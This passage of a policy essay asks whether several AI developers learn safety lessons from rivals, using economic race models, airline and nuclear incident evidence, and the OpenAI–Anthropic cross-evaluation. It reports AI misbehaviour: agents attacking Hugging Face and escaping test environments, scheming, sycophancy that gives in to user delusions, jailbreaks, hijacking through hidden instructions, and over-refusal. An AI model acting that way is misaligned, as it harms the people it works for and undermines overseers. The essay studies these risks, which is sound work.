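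Even a clear warning helps only if people act on it. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* predicts that attitudes will shift as AI becomes obviously more capable than people in many fields, but leaves open whether people will become more careful or simply let the AI decide.

Critics doubt that OpenAI would act soon enough. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, argued that the company's safety post tips it towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). A developer with that policy would learn mostly from harm that had already happened. MIRI objects in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* that OpenAI's plan for preventing superintelligence from killing everyone relies on unproven assumptions, which the company has a responsibility to prove. OpenAI said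 in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the downsides, such as accelerating an unsafe race, came to outweigh the upsides.

### Five developers and one flaw

Several developers are more likely than one to find a safety flaw, but they are also more likely to make an error that nobody can recover from. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw and a 2% chance of making such an error. By the earlier formula for open-weight releases, 1 − (1 − p)^n, the chance that at least one of five independent developers finds the flaw is 83%, and the chance that at least one makes an unrecoverable error is 9.6%.

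| Assumption | Somebody finds the flaw | Somebody makes an unrecoverable error |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 30% | 2% |
| Five independent developers | 83% | 9.6% |
| Five developers who all succeed or fail together half the time | 57% | 5.8% |
| Five developers who always succeed or fail together | 30% | 2% |
| Five developers who share one developer's researchers | 30% | 9.6% |

Suppose an undetected flaw later causes a catastrophe with probability q. The chance of avoiding both that catastrophe and an unrecoverable error is 0.98 × (1 − 0.7q) with one developer and 0.904 × (1 − 0.168q) with five. Five independent developers are safer if q is above about 14%. Below that, one developer is safer because the added risk of an unrecoverable error outweighs the better chance of finding the flaw.

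Real developers' errors are not independent. Followers stay close to the frontier through copying, distillation and shared open weights, which also make their systems alike, so developers are more likely to share a flaw and to overlook it. Because their errors tend to coincide, it is less likely that at least one developer makes an unrecoverable error than if they were independent. But if all their systems fail in the same way, nobody has a sound one to fall back on.

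In the last row of the table, the number of safety researchers is fixed, and each has the same small chance of finding the flaw. If they are split among five developers, each developer has a 7% chance of finding it, and all five together have the original 30%. If duplicated work took up half the researchers' time, their combined chance would fall to 16%. The chance of an unrecoverable error stays at 9.6% because each developer still runs its own powerful system. Under these assumptions, one developer is always safer than five.

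That result depends on researchers being interchangeable. Suppose instead that a developer's method can reveal only 30% of flaws, however many people use it. Five times as many researchers using that method would still find only 30%, while five teams with independent methods that each reveal 30% would together find 83%. A single developer could get the same benefit by setting up five such teams, if it were willing to pay for four approaches it thought inferior.

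The 83% chance that at least one developer finds the flaw is also useful only if the finder tells the others. If nobody reports anything, the chance that all five independently find the flaw is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%, so at least one developer almost always keeps running a flawed system.

### The best effort and the weakest link

The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished these two situations in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), a paper on public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they paid for them. He imagined an island where each citizen builds the sea wall along their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so everyone's safety depends on the least effort. In his other example, several missile batteries defend a city against a single incoming missile. Only one battery has to hit it, so the city's safety depends on the best effort.

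A safety discovery is a best-effort good if the discoverer shares it, because everyone can then use the best result. Containing dangerous systems is close to a weakest-link good, because one escape can harm everybody. Suppose four developers each have a 2% chance of a disastrous escape and a fifth has a 10% chance. The total risk is 17%, and more than half of it would disappear if the fifth developer stopped. A new developer therefore makes a useful discovery more likely but also adds to the risk of an escape. It matters whether that developer needs to run frontier systems, since a research group that studies other people's models adds discoveries and hardly any risk of escape.

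Hirshleifer found that people undersupply best-effort goods more than ordinary public goods, because each person hopes somebody else will make the effort. The problem is milder for weakest-link goods, such as the sea walls around an island, because nobody gains from others' walls while their own is low. But his island example assumes that everyone fears the flood. A developer that doubts AI could escape, or that cares more about being first, has little reason to match its rivals' precautions.

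### Waiting for somebody else to run the test

*Strategic Experimentation* (Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris, 1999) models a related problem, in which players repeatedly divide their time between an option with a known payoff and a risky one whose average payoff is unknown. Players see one another's results, so they learn as much from watching an experiment as from running it, and they experiment less than would be best for the group. But they also have a reason to experiment more, which Bolton and Harris call the encouragement effect. A good result now may persuade others to experiment later, and everyone learns from those experiments too.

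Safety tests with public results have the same problem. Suppose a test costs 10 and its result is worth 20 to every developer. A single developer would run the test. With five developers, each would run it if certain that nobody else would, but would prefer that another developer did. If they can't agree on who should run it and all follow the same strategy, each has a 16% chance of running the test, and there is a 42% chance that nobody does, although the result would be worth 100 to them in total. With two developers, the chance that nobody runs it is 25%.

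A developer gets something from its own tests that others don't, such as an earlier fix or a reputation for care, so real free-riding may be weaker than this. Laws can reduce it further, but a duty only to report results could discourage testing, because a developer would have to share its findings with rivals and would have nothing to report if it never looked for flaws. A law that requires each developer both to run certain tests and to report the results keeps developers from waiting for others to do the testing. A regulator could also assign different tests to different developers so that they don't all pay for the same one. Governments can avoid much of the problem by paying for tests themselves, as the United Kingdom and the United States do through AISI and CAISI.

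### A race in which rivals know too much

Free-riding makes developers do too little testing. Competition can also make them abandon precautions they already know how to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

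A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the teams' enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the level of safety that is best for it, given what the others do.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses

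s = µ / (en),

up to a maximum of 1. More teams mean less safety because each has a smaller chance of winning. A team that takes more risk pays for it only if it wins, so the risk costs less when winning is less likely.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the second best. The second team can win only if its safety level is more than Δ below the leader's. As long as the leader's safety is at most Δ/e, the second team doesn't find this worth the danger, so the leader chooses Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. This formalizes the claim that a lead lets a team be safer. Adding teams reduces safety because it shrinks the average gap, which is µ/(n + 1) with n teams.

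The table applies the formulas to two cases. In the first, capability matters little compared with risk-taking and the teams are bitter rivals. In the second, capability matters more and the rivalry is milder.

| What teams know | µ = 2, e = 1, two teams | Same, five teams | µ = 4, e = 0.5, two teams | Same, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
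| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

The figures are probabilities of disaster. The risk usually rises with more teams and with more knowledge of teams' capability, but there are exceptions to both. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams cut corners. With more teams, the winner is less likely to be weak, which is why five teams are slightly safer than two in one case. If capability matters little and enmity is low, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. Armstrong and colleagues mostly recommend encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them.

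AI companies publish benchmark scores and outsiders constantly rank them, so they know a lot about one another's released systems and less about the ones they hold back. That puts them between the last two rows. In the model, the harmful knowledge is about capability, but the learning argument requires developers to share failures. A developer can describe a flaw and its fix without saying how strong its newest system is. Some failures do reveal capability, such as an agent breaking out of a test environment. A regulator could collect those reports confidentially and pass on only the lesson.

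The model also assumes that the first AI decides everything. If progress is gradual, each new AI system gives its developer a smaller and more temporary advantage, so losing matters less and teams have less reason to cut corners. This would no longer hold if automated research let the first team to have it pull away from the rest.

### What a lone leader might miss

In the race model, a developer without rivals takes full precautions and never causes a disaster, because the model assumes that every team knows how to be safe and is unsafe only by choice. The case for several developers assumes instead that nobody yet knows which precautions work.

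Fewer outsiders would understand a lone leader's systems well enough to criticise them. The leader might also make the same mistake in its training and in the tests meant to catch it, because one group would probably design both. A rival has a commercial reason to find and publicise flaws that the leader has reason to play down.

Outside evaluators can do some of a rival's safety work without building another frontier system, but they depend on the leader for access, which it can easily limit. Thezvi, for example, complained that Anthropic and OpenAI had not given embedded evaluators everything the companies had promised. A rival, by contrast, can check its own models for a flaw found in the leader's without asking anyone's permission. But it can do this for the leader's newest flaws only if its models are advanced enough to have them, so rivals can tell the leader less as its lead grows.

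## What the record shows about shared safety learning

Researchers have studied learning from failure in aviation, spaceflight and banking, where records go back much further than in AI. Their results support the idea that failures make organisations safer, but offer less support for the idea that companies learn from their rivals' failures. The case for having several AI developers depends on this second idea.

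### Airlines

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US government agency, investigates airline accidents and publishes what it finds. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, used its reports on 310 American airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents between 1983 and 1997. Two readers sorted the causes of each event into 23 categories, such as pilot error or poor maintenance. The researchers then measured how varied each airline's causes had been over the previous three years, using

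variety = −Σ P_i ln P_i,

where P_i is the share of causes in category i. An airline whose events all had one cause scores 0, and one with four equally common causes scores 1.39.

Airlines with more varied failures had fewer events afterwards. The average rate was 4.07 events per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes across an airline's events lowered the rate by about 1.66, or two fifths of the average. The same increase in the variety of causes within single events lowered it by about 0.88, while an increase of one standard deviation in the number of earlier events lowered it by only about 0.2.

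An airline executive gave the researchers an example of how varied accidents can help an airline learn. One of his airline's pilots took off without de-icing the plane. Within a year, a maintenance crew forgot to replace the covers on two engines, which lost their oil in flight. The two accidents looked unrelated until the airline investigated both and realised that its staff were rushing because it put so much weight on departing on time. If both accidents had involved ice, the airline might have just blamed the pilots.

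Earlier safety work could also partly explain the statistics, because an airline that has already eliminated its most common cause of accidents will be left with a varied mixture of rarer ones. Haunschild and Sullivan adjusted for each airline's size, age, profits and earlier events, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

These results are about airlines learning from their own failures, and the evidence that they learn from other airlines is weaker. Airlines that flew many types of aircraft became safer as the industry as a whole accumulated miles, while airlines with simpler fleets did not. But technology also improved and regulation became stricter as total miles rose, and Haunschild and Sullivan acknowledge that their measure captures all of these.

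They also describe a lesson that did not spread. In 1995 British Airways recommended changes to the water deflector on Concorde, but Air France, the only other airline flying the plane, had not made them when one of its Concordes crashed in 2000.

### Rockets, banks and nuclear reactors

*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) found that organisations that launch satellites and other spacecraft learned more from failures than from successes, and forgot the lessons of failure more slowly. Launch failures are "high profile and hard to conceal", according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). A company can much more easily keep an AI model's failure in an internal test to itself.

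The most direct evidence on learning from others comes from American banks. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, found that other banks' troubles helped a bank survive, and that nearby troubles helped more than distant ones. Banks also learned more from other banks' near-failures than from their failures, though the failures and near-failures of savings institutions, a related kind of lender, were equally useful to them. If the same is true of AI, near misses are the most valuable incidents to share, and they are also the easiest to hide.

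The nuclear industry began sharing its near misses systematically only after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but noticed in time. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators made the same mistake, and part of the core melted. Engineers at the manufacturer had written internal warnings about Davis-Besse, but nobody had passed them on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

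American plant owners then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. INPO inspects and rates its members' plants and shares reports of what has gone wrong at each. The owners had a strong reason to cooperate, because another bad accident at any plant could have turned the public and regulators against all of them. INPO's own effect is hard to judge because every American operator joined and the government tightened its rules at about the same time.

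### How AI compares

AI developers have some of the same opportunities to learn from one another. They buy chips and training environments from the same suppliers, so a supplier that hears about a flaw from one customer could warn the rest, as the reactor manufacturer should have done. Some AI failures also become public. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, every other developer could see that such an attack was possible.

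But no agency investigates AI failures as the NTSB investigates crashes, and the record is short. Haunschild and Sullivan had data on 1,781 airline-years. Ten AI developers followed for three years would provide 30 developer-years, so with equally noisy data the margin of error would be nearly eight times as wide, too wide to detect even an effect as large as the one they found in airlines. Airlines also report how many flights they make. Without a similar count of the work AI agents do, nobody can tell whether a rise in incidents means that the agents have become more dangerous or just that companies use them more.

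A sparse record can also lead to wrong conclusions. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* shows that organisations form false beliefs about good management because they mostly observe those that survived. Suppose ten AI developers skip a safety test, and two of them have serious failures as a result but keep the failures private. A newcomer will see ten apparently successful products and may conclude that the test is unnecessary.

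### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some of their models' external filters for the tests. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. A version of Claude trained to be helpful without the usual refusals played the user in more than a thousand long conversations, and Claude Opus 4 scored the results without being told which model it was judging. OpenAI (2025) published its half on 27 August, the same day as Anthropic.

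| What the test measured | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with clearly harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often complied; o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were much more cautious |
| Flattering or agreeing with users too readily (sycophancy) | Anthropic | A problem in every model except o3 |
| Refusing harmless requests | Anthropic | Rare; most common in o3, at about 4% of conversations |
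| Putting the developer's instructions before the user's | OpenAI | Claude models were best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting attempts to get around safeguards (jailbreaks) | OpenAI | Claude models were weaker than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding made-up answers | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused less and invented more |
| Scheming against the user or developer | OpenAI | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did it least |

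The companies' models had different weaknesses in several of these tests, as the argument for having several developers predicts. Neither company's models were best at everything, so each company could see from the other's models that a better result was possible.

The most worrying form of sycophancy, in which a model encourages a user's apparent delusions, appeared in models from both companies and was especially common in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. The models usually objected at first but gave in after a few turns. Neither company could show the other how to prevent this, though o3 did avoid the milder forms of sycophancy.

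It is less clear how much either company learned. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched OpenAI's existing research priorities. It found Anthropic's unusual test scenarios more novel, such as those testing whether a model would report its operator's wrongdoing to the press. Bowman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's results had taught them about limitations in Claude, and that no single team can explore every useful way to test a model.

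The scores are a poor guide to which company's models were safer. OpenAI built its test of conflicting instructions from prompts that people had used to break its own models, so other models were likely to do better on it. This is also a good reason to exchange tests, because a developer that has fixed every failure in its own collection may still be vulnerable to failures that another company collected from a different model.

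OpenAI and Anthropic had not repeated their tests of each other's AI by the time they published the results. Anthropic wrote that it expected such closely coordinated work to be "a small part" of its safety testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. Anthropic also released some of its test materials for anyone to use, which is an easier way to share because it requires no negotiation with a rival.

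Competition also makes this kind of testing harder. Earlier in August, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. A rival could also use the access it needs for testing to copy the model. Anthropic could not run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, for example, and developers have since hidden reasoning more carefully to prevent distillation.

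Chinese developers have even less access. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude to them, so they can't legitimately test it and have few lawful ways to learn from its flaws unless somebody publishes them. American developers can download and test most leading Chinese models without asking, which makes flaws in these open-weight models easier for outsiders to find than flaws in Claude.

### How long lessons take to spread

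Bowman and colleagues wrote that companies do much of the research on testing alignment privately and publish it late or never, which creates blind spots. Three cases give a rough idea of the delays.

| Finding | When somebody knew | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses from the OpenAI and Anthropic tests | June to early July 2025 | 27 August 2025, 7 to 12 weeks later |
| OpenAI's agents' attack on Hugging Face | Mid-July 2026 | Within days, with detailed reports on 26 August, about six weeks later |
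| AISI's estimate that open models were 6 to 10 months behind in cyber skills | During 2025 | July 2026, at least six months later |

A delay of six to twelve weeks is shorter than most measured capability lags, which run from three to eight months. But after publication, a follower still has to understand the problem, find a fix that works on its own models and train a new version. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time it and Anthropic published, so some of the findings were about models that OpenAI had replaced.

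AISI's estimate took at least as long to reach the public as some of the skills took to reach open models. The lag had narrowed by then, so most defenders learned how long they had been getting to prepare only after that time had shrunk. AISI may have told governments and developers sooner, but most of the organisations that need to defend themselves would have had to wait.

The Hugging Face attack became public quickly because its victim was outside OpenAI and announced it. When a company's own safeguards contain a model's misbehavior, people outside the company may never find out. Banks learned most from near misses of this kind.

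The attack's effect on other developers is harder to establish. Amodei cited it in September when he called for slower development and for outside evaluators inside AI companies. When Anthropic later delayed training its next model, he said no incident had prompted the delay. The attack therefore seems to have changed what a rival's chief executive argued for, but whether it changed how his company trained its models is less certain.

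### Whether followers copy safety as well as capability

Followers copy capabilities because customers pay for them. Customers don't pay for refusals in the same way, and evidence on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 suggests that followers copy safeguards less thoroughly.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI added publicly available jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to write working attacks on known software flaws without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models.

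SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, reported a worse result. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. The results of the two evaluations match on cyber tasks with no declared bad intent. They differ on biology, where CAISI saw some refusals, probably because the questions were different.

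GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in the emails or documents that an AI agent reads. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on it in CAISI's tests. When CAISI searched automatically for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open models did, but not as long as the American closed ones. Hijacking harms the customer using the agent, so a developer has a commercial reason to prevent it.

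Some of the difference in refusals comes from how the companies distribute their models. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters switched on, as the public gets them. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, where any filters on Z.ai's service would not apply. That is a fair test of what an attacker could do with the downloaded model, but not of the safeguards on Z.ai's own service.

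Z.ai has also been less open than the leaders about safety. It reported no results of its own on GLM-5.2's safeguards, and The Next Web notes that it published no safety framework for the model, although it had promised to publish one when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024. Other Chinese organisations have done so. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025. So Z.ai probably knew what the leaders do. If it lacks an incentive to do the same, sharing more information will not fix the problem.

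The government could supply an incentive, but Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, says Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse in cybersecurity or biology. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, a modest step towards the leaders' practice of releasing risky models in stages. American evaluators had already published their criticisms of GLM-5.2, but Z.ai said it delayed the weights because of the new model's hacking ability.

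Leaders' safeguards are uneven too. Far.ai, another nonprofit, found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but xAI and Google can repair their models after release. Some companies are trying to protect open models with separate tools. Mistral, for example, released Shieldstral, a small open model that checks text and images against written rules. A business can put it in front of an open model to protect its customers, but an attacker running the open model can leave it out.

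### Arrangements for sharing

Most existing arrangements for sharing safety lessons are voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and in 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. They share this information privately, so outsiders can't judge how much of it is useful. The Chinese developers closest behind them are not members, so they don't benefit directly from what members share.

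California has gone further by making some reporting compulsory. Its 2025 law requires large developers to publish their security practices and to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days of discovering them. That is much faster than the six weeks it took for a detailed account of the Hugging Face attack to appear. But the state will report publicly on these incidents only once a year, starting in 2027, and will combine and anonymise them. A rival relying on that report could wait up to a year for a lesson, longer than most followers take to match the model that caused the incident. Combining incidents also removes the particular mix of causes behind each event, which is the detail airlines learned from.

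Embedded evaluators could spread lessons faster if the same organisation worked inside several companies, as INPO's inspectors visit every plant. An evaluator who saw a test fail at OpenAI could check for the same problem at Anthropic the following week, without telling anyone which company had it first. So far, the companies decide how much access evaluators get. An evaluator would also need permission to use at one company what it learned at another, and companies that fear losing their methods may refuse.

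Public testers such as AISI and CAISI avoid part of this problem because they can publish findings about any open-weight model without its developer's consent. OpenAI concluded from its exercise with Anthropic that such organisations were especially well placed to build shared testing tools, which would make it easier for developers to run one another's tests.
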